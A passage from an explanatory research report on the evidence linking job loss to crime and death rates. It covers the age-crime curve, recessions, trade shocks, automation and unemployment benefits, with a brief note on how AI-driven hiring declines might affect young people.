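The layoffs Rose studied may also differ from those Zhang studied. Rose had wage records only for people who had been supervised by the state's corrections department, so he counted a layoff when 30 to 90 percent of a firm's long-serving employees from this group, usually six or seven people, left in one quarter. Some employers may have dismissed workers with criminal records and kept everyone else, and those workers could have had more trouble finding another job than people who lost theirs in a general layoff.

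### Displaced workers' sons

Zhang's objection is weak when the person who commits the crime is not the person who lost the job. Few parents lose a job because police arrest their son. Britto and his co-authors used a register of mostly poor families who had applied for social programmes to study the relatives of workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Adult sons who lived with a displaced parent, who were 22 years old on average, were 18 percent more likely to be prosecuted. Their yearly risk rose by 0.19 percentage points from a base of 1.06 percent.

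This increase amounts to 19 extra prosecutions per 10,000 sons each year, compared with 12 per 10,000 among the displaced men in the main study. The estimate for sons is much less certain, with a margin of error from almost no increase to about 35 percent. The sons were as likely to have a job as before, so losing work themselves does not seem to explain the rise. Crime did not clearly change among displaced workers' brothers, or among the male partners of women who lost their jobs.

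In Medellín, arrests also rose among young relatives in the laid-off worker's household. Long-serving Danish workers had more savings and better benefits than most Brazilian families, and the effect of job loss on their sons was small and appeared only a year later.

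## How does age change the effect of job loss on crime?

The number of extra crimes after a layoff depends on how often the workers would have offended anyway and on how much job loss raises that rate. Both seem to be higher for the young. People in their twenties commit far more crime than people in their fifties, and in Brazil job loss raised young men's offending by a larger percentage than older men's. Layoff studies leave out young people who never find a first job, but a weak job market seems to raise their offending for years.

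### The age-crime curve

Offending rises through adolescence, peaks in the late teens or early twenties and then falls, a pattern criminologists call the age-crime curve. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet found it in French records almost two hundred years ago. The psychologist Terrie Moffitt (1993) describes a steep version in which official crime rates peak at about age 17, the number of active offenders falls by more than half by the early twenties, and almost 85 percent of former delinquents have stopped offending by 28.

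In 1983 the American criminologists Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson claimed that the age-crime curve has the same shape in every society, period and social group, and for every type of crime. They added in *Distinction Between Crime and Criminality* (1986) that a person's tendency to commit crime probably stays the same through life. They thought people offend less as they age for biological reasons, not because their circumstances change.

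Tittle and Grasmick (1997), in *Criminal Behavior and Age*, divide the theory into three claims: the age-crime curve does not vary, social science cannot explain it, and age does not change the effect of anything else linked to crime. If the last claim is right, job loss should affect a 57-year-old man's offending as much as a 22-year-old's.

David Farrington, a British criminologist, replied that the age-crime curve mostly reflects how many people offend at each age, not how often each offender does. Crime falls in adulthood largely because people stop offending. A displaced worker in his fifties has therefore usually never offended or stopped long ago, so job loss would have to start or restart his offending. Britto and colleagues found evidence of both effects in Brazil, where job loss raised first prosecutions and repeat ones.

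The American sociologist Darrell Steffensmeier and his co-authors disputed the claim that the age-crime curve is always the same. The encyclopedia entry *Age and Crime* summarises their 1989 argument that the peak age, the median age of offenders and the speed at which offending declines after the peak all differ between offences and between periods. Hirschi and Gottfredson had accepted that such details vary but thought them trivial, so the two sides disagreed partly about how much variation a "constant" shape allows.

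### A flatter curve

Recent American data favour Steffensmeier. The National Institute of Justice's *Exhibit 1* gives arrest rates by age for 2020. It does not name the offence, but the rates are far too low for all arrests and about right for violent crime.

| Age | Arrests per 100,000 people, 2020 |
|---|---|
| 17 | 234 |
| 18 | 298 |
| 22 | 341 |
| 25–29 | 346 |
| 35–39 | 265 |
| 45–49 | 137 |
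| 55–59 | 78 |
| 60–64 | 46 |

The rate barely changes between ages 22 and 29, and is higher for people in their late thirties than for 17-year-olds. Arrests for all offences peak at a similar age. The FBI table *Arrests by Age, 2019* lists about 126,000 arrests of 17-year-olds, 201,000 of 22-year-olds and an average of 233,000 for each year of age from 25 to 29.

The curve flattened because crime fell most among the young. *Trends in Youth Arrests* (2022), from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP), reports that the arrest rate for violent crime fell 79 percent between 1994 and 2020 among people aged 15 to 17, and 67 percent among those aged 18 to 20. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) reports that juveniles accounted for 19 percent of all arrests in 1980 and about 7 percent in 2024. In 2024, the arrest rate was 85 percent below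 its peak for boys and 66 percent below its peak for adult men. The juvenile rate rose somewhat after 2020, but the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) shows juvenile arrests falling faster than adult arrests again in 2025, by 5 percent for violent crime and 12 percent for property crime.

Arrests also depend on what the police do, and police may have become more lenient with teenagers. In a national survey, crime victims judged the offender to be aged 12 to 17 in 9.3 percent of violent incidents in 2022 (Tapp, Thompson and colleagues, 2024, *Crimes Involving Juveniles, 1993–2022*). Juveniles made up 9.9 percent of arrests for violent crime that year, so the arrest figures do not seem to miss many young offenders.

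The flatter curve may partly reflect differences between generations. People who were 40 in 2020 were teenagers in the mid-1990s, when youth arrests were at their highest, and some of them may have kept offending. Today's teenagers may therefore have lower arrest rates at 40 than 40-year-olds have now. Either way, arrest rates fall steeply after 40. In 2020, the rate at ages 55 to 59 was less than a quarter of the rate at 22.

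### Age in the layoff studies

The main Norwegian study only includes men up to age 40, so the 20 percent rise in criminal charges it found may not hold for older men. The Danish men were 30 to 49 when they lost their jobs, so if the 39 percent rise in their offending is right, job loss can raise crime among men well past their teens.

Only the Brazilian study, which covers men aged 20 to 50, has enough workers to show in detail how the effect changes with age. Britto and his co-authors used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits workers into groups by traits such as age, time in the job, schooling and pay to find the splits where the effect of job loss differs most. It chooses the splits with one part of the data and estimates the effects with another, to avoid counting chance patterns as real differences.

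The estimated rise in crime after job loss ranged from 7 percent in the least affected tenth of workers to 68 percent in the most affected tenth. Age and time in the job mattered most, and each still mattered when the researchers held the other constant. Education made no difference, and pay made very little.

| | Half with smaller effects | Half with larger effects |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 33.4 | 28.9 |
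| Average time in the job | 24 months | 13 months |

Britto and colleagues found that both younger and older men committed more crime after losing a job, but the increase was smaller for older men. The estimated effect was positive for 98 percent of the men, although the abstract describes it as "entirely driven by young and low-tenure workers". The researchers suggest that young and recently hired workers run out of money sooner. They have less in savings and receive less severance pay, and those with under six months in the job get no unemployment benefit.

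These results count against Hirschi and Gottfredson's claim that age does not alter the effect of other causes of crime. In Brazil, young men had a higher baseline crime rate and a larger percentage rise after job loss, so the effect was larger for them in both absolute and percentage terms.

### The same layoff at 22 and at 57

Suppose that 10,000 workers aged 22 and 10,000 workers aged 57 lose their jobs, and that job loss raises arrests by 20 percent in both groups, as it raised charges in Norway. The 2020 rates give the baseline for violent crime. The baseline for all offences must be estimated, because the FBI table gives arrest counts, not rates. The table covers areas with 229.7 million residents. About 1.3 percent of Americans are 22, and a similar share are in each single year of age in the late fifties, so about 3 million of those residents are at each of these ages. Dividing the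 arrest counts by 3 million gives about 670 arrests a year per 10,000 people at 22 and 190 at 57.

| Per 10,000 workers in a year | Violent crime | All offences |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrests at 22 | 34 | 670 |
| Usual arrests at 57 | 8 | 190 |
| Extra arrests at 22, 20% rise | 6.8 | 134 |
| Extra arrests at 57, 20% rise | 1.6 | 38 |
| Extra arrests at 57, 7% rise | 0.5 | 13 |
| Extra arrests at 57, no effect | 0 | 0 |

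Even if job loss has the same relative effect at both ages, the younger group has about four times as many extra arrests as the older group. In the 7 percent row, which uses the effect for the least affected tenth of Brazilian workers, the younger group has about ten times as many. If job loss has no effect on men of 57, all the extra crime comes from the younger group. Nobody has established which case is right, because the Norwegian and Brazilian samples stop at ages 40 and 50.

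The figures cover both sexes and count only offences that lead to an arrest. Men account for 73 percent of adult arrests, so the figures for men alone would be about 50 percent higher at both ages. The 20 percent rise may be too high for the United States, where Duan Zhang's nine-state study ruled out an increase of more than 7 percent in convictions. A 7 percent rise at both ages would mean 47 extra arrests at 22 and 13 at 57.

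A more serious problem is that the baseline includes people without jobs. In Brazil, about 0.4 percent of men who stayed employed all year were prosecuted, whatever their age. A 20 percent rise from that level would add 8 prosecutions per 10,000 men, for young and old alike. Among men who lost their jobs, up to 1 percent of those aged 18 to 20 were prosecuted that year, and the share fell with age. The gap between young and old displaced workers is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests for people with steady careers, and closer to the table's figure for young men who move in and out of short-lived jobs.

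Deaths follow the opposite pattern, since older men had far more of the extra deaths after the Danish closures.

### Young people who never get a first job

Layoff studies include only people who have held a job, often for several years. They leave out school leavers who cannot find a first job, even though offending is most common at that age.

Bell, Bindler and Machin (2014), in *Crime Scars*, studied what happens to people who leave school in a recession. They published the final version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2018. Their main analysis follows groups of men born in the same year and living in the same American state or British region, from age 16 to 39. In simplified form, their equation is:

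ln(crime) = βU + g(age) + cohort + region + year + controls

U is the unemployment rate in the state or region when the group reached school-leaving age, and g(age) is a smooth curve that allows for the usual rise and fall of crime with age. The cohort, region and year terms remove effects shared by everyone born in the same year, in the same place or in the same calendar year. The estimate of β therefore comes from comparing people who left school at the same time in different places. In 2010, for example, unemployment was 3.8 percent in North Dakota and 12.7 percent in Michigan.

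The researchers also used census data on who was in prison and a British survey that asked people whether police had ever arrested them. The table shows the effect of a recession that raises unemployment by 5 percentage points.

| Group | Outcome | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| American men aged 16–39 | Arrests | about 7.5% |
| American men aged 18–39 | In prison | 5.5% |
| American men who did not finish high school | In prison | 7% |
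| British men aged 16–39 | Convictions | 4% |
| British survey respondents | Ever arrested | 5.7% |
| British survey respondents who left school at 16 | Ever arrested | 8% |

In a short summary of the research, Bell and colleagues put the rise in American arrests at 10.2 percent, so the exact size depends on the version. The rise in imprisonment is about 15 extra prisoners per 10,000 men, from a base of about 280, and about 59 per 10,000 among men who did not finish high school, from a base of about 840. Like intent-to-treat estimates, these figures are averages over whole generations, including the many people who found work and were never likely to offend, so the effect on those who could not find a job must be larger.

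The effect was strongest in the first few years after school, but arrests were still higher more than a decade later. In Britain the effect on property crime disappeared after 15 to 20 years, but the rise in charges after Norwegian layoffs was no longer significant after four. Bell and his co-authors suggest that people who turn to crime early learn how to do it, while a criminal record reduces what they can earn legally. Of British men over 25 convicted in 2002, 72 percent had a criminal record from their teens.

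In Britain, the unemployment rate when people were 16 had no detectable effect on whether those who stayed in education until at least 18 were ever arrested. They should not have been looking for work at 16, so this makes it less likely that the researchers' results merely reflect higher crime in some places. But high unemployment also means that more parents are out of work, and the adult sons of displaced Brazilian workers faced more prosecutions, so parents' job losses could explain part of the effect. In the American data, unemployment when the men were children or in their twenties also had an effect, though a smaller one than unemployment at 16.

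If AI leads employers to hire fewer young people, the crime that follows could be missing from any count based on displaced workers, because nobody would have lost a job. It could also last longer than the crime that follows a layoff. However, the percentages in the table can't be used directly as a forecast, because Bell and his co-authors used the unemployment rate for workers of all ages. A 5-point rise in that rate is a severe recession, and a fall in hiring that affects mainly the young would raise it by much less. They cite studies from France and Sweden that measured youth unemployment and found strong links with crime. In France, overall unemployment had no such effect.

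The effect also depends heavily on which young people are out of work. In the United States, it came almost entirely from men who had not finished high school. College graduates showed no effect, but the researchers measured unemployment when the graduates were 16, so the result doesn't show what happens when people leave college in a bad job market. The Danish finding that university-educated men committed no more crime after losing their jobs is somewhat more reassuring. If AI mainly removes entry-level jobs for graduates, the direct effect on crime could be small. But graduates who cannot find professional work may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to school leavers, who are more likely to turn to crime.

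There would probably be fewer extra crimes than in the past, even if crime rose by the same percentages. Bell and his co-authors studied arrests and convictions between 1980 and 2010, and young Americans now have far lower arrest rates than they did for most of that period.

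## Why do some waves of job loss raise local death rates and others lower them?

Workers who lose their jobs become more likely to die, yet American death rates have usually fallen when unemployment rises.

Ruhm (2000), in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?*, compared death rates and unemployment across the American states from 1972 to 1991. When unemployment rose, total deaths fell, as did deaths from eight of the ten causes he examined. Suicide was the main exception. Ruhm (2003) estimated that each one-point fall in a state's unemployment rate went with 0.5 percent more deaths overall, 3 percent more traffic deaths and 0.4 percent more deaths from cardiovascular disease.

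This pattern weakened in the following two decades, and the recession of 2007–2009 was far deeper than usual. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared 741 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate local job markets. For every extra percentage point that unemployment rose in a zone between 2007 and 2009, its age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5 percent. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, so a recession of that size would lower mortality by about 2.3 percent a year. The effect lasted at least ten years. Of the 300 or so experts surveyed for the paper, half thought the recession had raised American mortality, and only 27 percent thought it had lowered it.

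Working-age people moved into the hardest-hit areas less often, so an apparent fall in death rates could partly reflect a fall in population that the official estimates missed. Finkelstein and colleagues checked this by following older Americans in Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and allowed for moves by using where each person had lived in 2003. Death rates still fell, by 0.37 percent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment instead of 0.51 percent. Cancer death rates did not change, which also counts against a population error, because such an error would have lowered the measured death rate from every cause.

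### How both findings can be true

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, 50,000 are in the labour force and 800 die in a normal year. If unemployment rises by one point, 500 more people are out of work. If their death rate doubles, the upper end of what Sullivan and von Wachter found soon after layoffs in Pennsylvania, about 2 more of them die each year. Yet the Great Recession estimate implies 4 fewer deaths in the city as a whole. Both findings can be right if the recession prevents about 6 deaths among everyone else.

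More than 500 people will have lost a job, because some find new work quickly. If these additional job losses also cause deaths, the recession must be preventing more than 6 deaths elsewhere for the total to stay the same. Comparisons of displaced workers with their neighbours don't capture this shared benefit or any shared harm.

Consistent with this explanation, about three-quarters of the deaths that the Great Recession prevented would have been among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had jobs.

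Cleaner air is the best-supported reason why some waves of job loss lower death rates. Factories, power stations and vehicles produce less pollution in a recession, including fine particles that pass through the lungs into the blood and damage the heart. The level of these particles fell by about 1.7 percent for each percentage point rise in unemployment. Finkelstein and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much of the fall in deaths was due to cleaner air. Applying earlier research on daily pollution gave 17 to 35 percent. Adjusting for each county's change in pollution gave about 20 percent. Using recessions in upwind counties to predict the change in pollution suggested that cleaner air could explain the whole fall. Each method relies on strong assumptions, so a fifth is a reasonable lower estimate and the upper estimate is very uncertain.

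Fewer road deaths account for about another 7 percent. Better care for the elderly is a more doubtful explanation. Stevens and colleagues found that from 1978 to 2006, nursing homes had more and better staff when unemployment was high, presumably because people had fewer other jobs to choose from. But in the Great Recession, staffing did not improve in harder-hit areas, and mortality fell by 0.5 percent both among older people who had recently been in a nursing home and among those who had not.

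Ruhm suggested that people also live more healthily in bad times, since smoking and obesity rise when the economy strengthens. The evidence from 2007–2009 is too imprecise to confirm or exclude small improvements in these habits, but deaths fell immediately, while the benefits of quitting smoking take years to build up.

It is unclear why suicide rose with unemployment in Ruhm's data but fell in the areas that the Great Recession hit hardest, by 1.7 percent per point of unemployment in 2010–2016. Cleaner air may partly explain the decline, since other research links pollution to suicide. The decline does not contradict the rise in suicide among displaced Danish men, who were a small part of the population, but it means that a local suicide rate is a poor guide to what happens to people who lose their jobs.

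All these estimates come from comparing places, so they leave out anything that affected the whole country equally, such as the stock market crash.

### Deaths after NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and removed most barriers to trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico over 10 to 15 years. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026), in *Trading Goods for Lives*, measured how exposed each American commuting zone was to new competition from Mexico. In simplified form, an area's exposure is:

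exposure = Σⱼ (share of the area's 1980 jobs in industry j) × (1990 US tariff on industry j) × (Mexico's export strength in industry j)

Export strength is Mexico's share of world exports in an industry divided by Mexico's share of all world exports, leaving out trade with the United States. The researchers express it relative to the average industry. If 10 percent of an area's jobs are in an industry with a 15 percent tariff, and Mexico's export strength in that industry is twice the average, the industry adds 0.10 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.03 to the area's exposure.

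The exposure measure is scaled so that 1 equals the gap between the average area in the most exposed quarter of the country and the average area in the least exposed quarter. A gap of that size raised annual mortality by 1.9 percent between 1994 and 2008. The average area had an exposure of 0.35, and 0.35 × 1.9 gives approximately the main result, a rise of 0.68 percent. The death rate in 1993 was about 930 per 100,000, so this is roughly 6 extra deaths a year per 100,000 residents.

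Areas with many factories might have been getting sicker anyway, so Finkelstein and colleagues compared areas in the same region with similar shares of manufacturing but different industries. Death rates in more and less exposed areas had moved together from 1986 to 1993. A gap then opened and widened as tariffs fell and jobs disappeared, averaging 1.0 percent in 1994–2000 and 2.7 percent in 2001–2008. Adjusting for Chinese imports and for where the opioid epidemic hit hardest made little difference. Comparing counties instead of commuting zones gave somewhat smaller effects.

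Mortality rose in every age group and among both sexes.

| Age in 1994 | Rise in men's mortality | Rise in women's mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| 25–44 | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| 45–64 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.1% |

*Most exposed quarter of areas compared with the least exposed, 1994–2008.*

Men aged 25 to 44 had the largest relative rise in death rates and also lost the most jobs. But older people die at much higher rates, so those aged 65 and over accounted for about half of the extra deaths, and men aged 25 to 64 for about a third. Deaths from almost every major cause increased, including drugs and suicide.

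Finkelstein and colleagues consider their results similar in size to the Pennsylvania ones. In their data, a one-percentage-point fall in the share of people with jobs raised deaths by about 1.5 percent. They assume that such a fall means about 10 percent of workers were displaced, and conclude that job loss raises a worker's risk of death by 15 percent. But this calculation doesn't account for age, and only about a quarter of American deaths occur before 65. If a tenth of workers lost their jobs and became 17 percent more likely to die, total deaths would rise by less than 0.5 percent (0.27 × 0.10 × 0.17), about a third of the actual increase. Either job loss harmed these workers far more than the Pennsylvania men, or most of the extra deaths were among people who had not lost a job.

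The second possibility seems more likely, given how many of the dead were old. Women, mostly widows, accounted for about three-quarters of the extra deaths among the elderly. The researchers suspect these women lost financial help when their children or grandchildren lost work. In a national survey, widows over 65 received about twice as much from younger relatives as married women did. This is suggestive, but nobody has checked whether families in the exposed areas cut their support.

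### Chinese imports and robots

In October 2000, Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations, which exposed some American regions to much more import competition than others. Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, found that fatal drug overdoses among white people rose in the more exposed areas relative to the others. The rise coincided with a worse job market and more disability insurance claims, and neither earlier trends nor state opioid laws explained it. This is consistent with the increase in overdoses after car plant closures.

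*Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, an earlier draft by Pierce and Schott (2016), reported more suicides and related deaths in exposed counties, especially among white men, but fewer fatal heart attacks. About half of the deaths that the Great Recession prevented would have been from heart disease. A shock to factory jobs may therefore bring some of the same health benefits as a recession, even when it raises deaths overall.

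Automation is a closer parallel to job loss caused by AI. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) studied the spread of industrial robots in the United States between 1993 and 2007, using differences in automation that local conditions did not cause. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and 4 more per 100,000 women of that age. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and cardiovascular disease all contributed. Automation raised overdose deaths among working-age adults by an estimated 12 percent over the period. These are averages over whole populations, so they can't show whether the people who died had lost their jobs.

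Robots also made factory work safer. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022) reports about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher. Yet drug- and alcohol-related deaths and mental health problems increased in the more exposed areas, so more dangerous work does not explain those deaths.

### Factory jobs and other jobs

The NAFTA study compares these results with the recession results by estimating how much mortality changes when the share of people with jobs falls by one percentage point, for each of four kinds of job loss.

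| Source of the job losses | Share of the lost jobs that were in manufacturing | Change in mortality per one-point fall in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yearly ups and downs, 1986–2008 | 33% | −0.35% |
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |
| NAFTA | 82% | +1.4% |
| Chinese imports | 91% | +1.5% |

Mortality rose where most of the lost jobs were in factories and fell where most were in other sectors. Job losses from trade and from recessions differ in many other ways, so Finkelstein and colleagues looked for the same pattern within the Great Recession, when some areas lost mainly factory jobs and others lost mainly jobs in other sectors. A one-percentage-point fall in manufacturing employment raised mortality by 1.4 percent, and a one-percentage-point fall in other employment lowered it by 1.1 percent.

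Estimates from the recession data alone predict that death rates would rise 1.1 percent after NAFTA and 1.4 percent after the growth in Chinese imports, close to the 1.4 and 1.5 percent estimated from the trade shocks themselves. This is the strongest evidence for the pattern, because the predictions did not use data on deaths after the trade shocks. The recession estimates also imply that a downturn would leave an area's death rate unchanged if a little over 40 percent of the lost jobs were in manufacturing.

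The estimates assume that each shock affected mortality only through employment, but cheaper imports, for example, could also affect it by changing what people buy. The study also groups builders, shop assistants and office staff together, so it doesn't show how losing office jobs alone would affect mortality.

### Why factory jobs might be different

Who lost the jobs does not seem to explain why death rates rose after some losses and fell after others. Manufacturing employs many men in their prime working years, so deaths might have risen because men lost work, whatever the industry. In the most direct test of this explanation, Finkelstein and colleagues divided the Great Recession's job losses into those among men aged about 25 to 44 and those among everyone else. In both groups, mortality rose after manufacturing losses and fell after losses in other industries. However, the researchers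 had to estimate local employment by age and sex from survey data.

Factory jobs may also affect people other than the men who hold them, though the evidence for this is weaker. *Ecological factors associated with suicide mortality among non-Hispanic whites* compares 704 commuting zones and finds lower suicide rates where manufacturing employs a larger share of the workforce. A typical difference in that share between areas was associated with a suicide rate 7 percent lower among men, 12 percent lower among women aged 20 to 64 and 16 percent lower among women aged 65 and over. Areas with more manufacturing differ in many other ways, so this correlation may not be causal.

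The wage explanation is still conjecture. Factory jobs tend to pay more, last longer and have stronger unions than other jobs open to the same workers, so losing one may set a worker back more. Nobody has tested whether areas that lost better-paid factory jobs had more deaths than areas that lost worse-paid ones. The Pennsylvania study offers some evidence against the wage explanation, because mortality rose by amounts that were not significantly different among men displaced from manufacturing and other displaced men. If factory workers suffer no more than others when they lose a job, the cause may be what happens to the rest of the area.

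Pollution can explain why deaths fall in a recession, but it probably can't explain why they rise when factories close, since closing a factory should make the air cleaner. Finkelstein and colleagues found no effect of NAFTA on pollution, but they had complete readings for only 234 counties, so they could easily have missed one. Robots could be different because a factory that replaces its workers may go on producing, and polluting, as much as before. The area would then suffer the harm of the job losses without the benefit of cleaner air, though this too is untested.

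Job losses in manufacturing may also do more damage because they hit a few places hard. Manufacturing accounted for about 12 percent of jobs in 2006, and about half of people aged 16 and over had a job in the payroll data. A one-point fall in the share of people employed therefore removes about a sixth of an area's factory jobs if all the losses are in manufacturing, but only about 2 percent of its other jobs if all the losses are elsewhere. Losing that many factory jobs could mean the closure of a plant that supports a whole town.

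The evidence is indirect and mixed. Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney studied nearly three dozen countries over 200 years and concluded that small recessions go with lower mortality and large ones with higher mortality. In Denmark, plant closures raised deaths much more where unemployment was already high. But in the Great Recession, each point of unemployment lowered mortality by about as much in badly hit commuting zones as in mildly hit ones, so a larger shock does not by itself make mortality rise. Commuting zones are also too large to show what happened in a single factory town. *Decomposing County-Level Working-Age Mortality Trends in the United States* uses counties and links 15 extra deaths per 100,000 working-age people in rural Tennessee to the decline of manufacturing between about 2000 and 2016, but it can't show that the decline caused them.

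The loss of local institutions is the hardest explanation to test. A large factory may support a union, churches, clubs and the tax revenue that pays for clinics, and these could all shrink when it closes. In Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien's *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, automation by robots seems to have done less harm where public benefits were more generous and social capital (the strength of local ties and associations) was greater. O'Brien and colleagues found that generous Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and unemployment insurance reduced the effect of automation on suicides and overdoses among middle-aged men. The effect also varied with states' laws on unions and minimum wages. These findings suggest that local institutions and public benefits protect people after layoffs, but they don't show that layoffs weaken those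 institutions. To show that lost institutions cause the extra deaths, researchers would have to measure local institutions before and after factories close, and compare the results with what happens when other employers leave.

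## Is the harm caused by lost income, idle time or lost status?

Displaced workers lose their pay, daily routine and status as someone with a job at the same time, so comparing them with people who kept their jobs shows only the combined effect. To separate the effects, researchers need cases in which one of these changes while the others stay much the same. The answer matters for policy because a government can replace pay far more easily than routine or status.

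### Lower earnings and the death rate

Sullivan and von Wachter calculated how much of the lasting 10 to 15 percent rise in the Pennsylvania men's death rate lower earnings alone would account for. Men who had earned 10 percent less in 1974–79, before the layoffs, were about 5 percent more likely to die in any later year. Displacement cut average earnings by 15 to 20 percent in the long run, so it should have raised the death rate by 7.5 to 10 percent. Men whose pay had varied more from quarter to quarter also died sooner, so the researchers repeated the calculation for unstable earnings.

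| | Change after displacement | Change in death rate per 1% change | Predicted rise in death rate | Share of the lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | 15–20% lower | 0.5% | 7.5–10% | 50–75% |
| Variability of earnings | 16% higher | 0.2% | 3.2% | 20–25% |

At face value, the two together would explain most of the lasting effect. But the calculation assumes that lower earnings caused men to die sooner. Poor health could have caused both the low earnings and the early deaths, even though the researchers measured earnings years before most of the deaths. They cite a Swedish study of lottery winners in which adjusting for initial health weakened the link between earnings and mortality by about a third. The same correction would cut the share explained by average earnings to between a third and a half.

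Men who lost more pay had larger increases in mortality, and once the researchers adjusted for each man's change in earnings, displacement itself had no significant effect. This doesn't prove that lost pay raised mortality. A man who becomes depressed after a layoff may struggle to find a good job and also die early, in which case the depression would explain both his low pay and his early death.

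To get around this problem, Sullivan and von Wachter compared groups of men instead of individuals. Some industries and large employers pay more than others for similar work, and a man who has to leave one loses that premium regardless of his state of mind. Groups with larger average pay losses did have larger increases in mortality, but in most versions of the analysis the link was 40 to 50 percent weaker than among individuals. They still do not call the link causal, because the groups that lost the most pay may also have suffered most in other ways.

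Lost pay is a much weaker explanation for the deaths soon after a layoff. If the relationship between earnings and mortality in Pennsylvania were causal, even a man who lost half his earnings would be only about 40 percent more likely to die, but the death rate rose by 50 to 100 percent. In Finland, lost earnings could explain less than a quarter of the early extra deaths. Lost pay therefore best explains the lasting rise in mortality, but that rise is the less certain part of the Pennsylvania results.

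### Crime when benefits start and stop

Brazil's unemployment insurance allows a cleaner test of the effect of income, because eligibility depends on a cutoff date. Workers dismissed without cause can claim three to five months of benefits if they have worked continuously for the previous six months and at least 16 months have passed since the last layoff for which they claimed. A man who claimed after a layoff on January 1, 2010 could claim again if he lost his next job on May 10, 2011, but not if he lost it on April 20. Men laid off just before and just after the cutoff should be alike except that only the later group can claim benefits. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

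Britto and colleagues applied it to about 271,000 men who lost their jobs within 60 days of their cutoff. Their equation is:

Yᵢ = α + βDᵢ + f(Xᵢ) + εᵢ

Yᵢ equals 1 if man i was prosecuted for a crime after the layoff and 0 otherwise. Xᵢ is the number of days by which he passed or missed the cutoff, and f(Xᵢ) lets the risk of prosecution change smoothly with Xᵢ. Dᵢ equals 1 if he passed the cutoff, so β is the jump in the risk of prosecution there. Before their layoffs, men on either side of the cutoff had similar prosecution rates.

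| | All men | Aged 29 or under | Aged 30 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution rate at the cutoff, first 6 months | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.31% |
| Effect of qualifying, first 6 months | −21% | −30% | −8% |
| Effect of qualifying, first 3 years | −3% | −10% | +7% |

The estimate of a 21 percent fall is imprecise. If benefits had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The effect on men aged 30 and over was not statistically significant. About 1,300 men had to qualify for benefits to prevent one recorded prosecution.

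Qualifying raised the share of men who drew benefits by only 57 percentage points, partly because some men who didn't qualify could claim payments left over from their last layoff. Dividing the 21 percent fall by 0.57 gives a fall of 37 percent among the men who drew benefits because they qualified. That would cancel a 59 percent rise in crime. Job loss raised prosecutions by 23 percent on average and by up to 68 percent among the most affected workers, who were mostly young and recently hired, like many of the men in this sample. The researchers conclude that benefits completely offset the effect of job loss on crime. This is plausible for these men, but the estimate is too uncertain to be sure.

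The gap between the groups disappeared as soon as the payments stopped. In a separate analysis, Britto and his co-authors followed 3.2 million people who had used up all five months of benefits and compared them with similar people in work. Arrests in the act of committing a crime rose by 36 percent immediately after the last payment, and by 55 percent among younger workers. This timing is strong evidence that lost income is the cause, because these men had already been out of work for months. When the benefits ended, they had no more free time and no lower status than the week before, but they had less money.

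The researchers think many of the men had run out of cash. Other research found that Brazilians' spending also drops suddenly when their benefits end, even though they know the date in advance and could in principle save for it.

### Time on their hands

Brazilian men who qualified for benefits after losing a job committed less crime than men who just missed out, even though they spent more time out of work. They worked 39 percent fewer months in the first six months, their unemployment lasted 25 percent longer, and only about 1 percent of recipients attended training. If job loss raised crime mainly by giving people more chances to get into trouble, the men with benefits should have committed more of it.

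But the benefits gave men both more money and more free time, so the result shows only that money had the stronger effect. Idle time could still have raised crime slightly.

Norwegian police records include the date of each offence, which allows a more direct test. A man who loses his job gains free time from Monday to Friday but not at the weekend, so any effect of idleness should appear mainly on workdays. Rege and colleagues found that crime rose on both after a layoff, but by more on workdays. The pattern differed by type of crime:

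- **Property crime** rose as much at weekends as on workdays, so idle time probably had little to do with it. The researchers attribute the increase to lost earnings.
- **Alcohol and drug offences**, which include drunk driving, rose mainly on workdays.
- **Serious traffic offences** also rose mainly on workdays, but some of the men may have taken new jobs with a longer drive.
- **Violent crime** rose only slightly more on workdays, and the estimates are imprecise. Rege and her co-authors note that violence needs a victim, and more potential victims may be around at weekends, which could hide an effect of free time.

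The Norwegian and Brazilian results are compatible. Both suggest that money is the main reason for property crime. The Norwegian data also suggest that idle time contributes to drinking and driving offences, an effect that would hardly show up in a Brazilian total that combines all prosecutions.

Idleness doesn't fully explain the Norwegian drinking offences either, because charges for alcohol and drugs, like those for violence, began to rise in the year before the men lost their jobs. Norwegian employers usually have to give at least three months' notice, so some of these men knew they would be out of work. Rege and her co-authors suggest that distress weakened the men's self-control and that free weekdays then gave them more opportunity to drink. They had no direct measure of distress, and reverse causality could also explain some of the early rise.

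There is little sign that free time itself shortens lives. In Pennsylvania, time out of work after displacement had no significant effect on mortality.

### What work provides besides pay

In the 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose main industry had collapsed. One woman who had lost her factory job told them she missed more than her wages, because a person shut up at home all day "isn't really alive".

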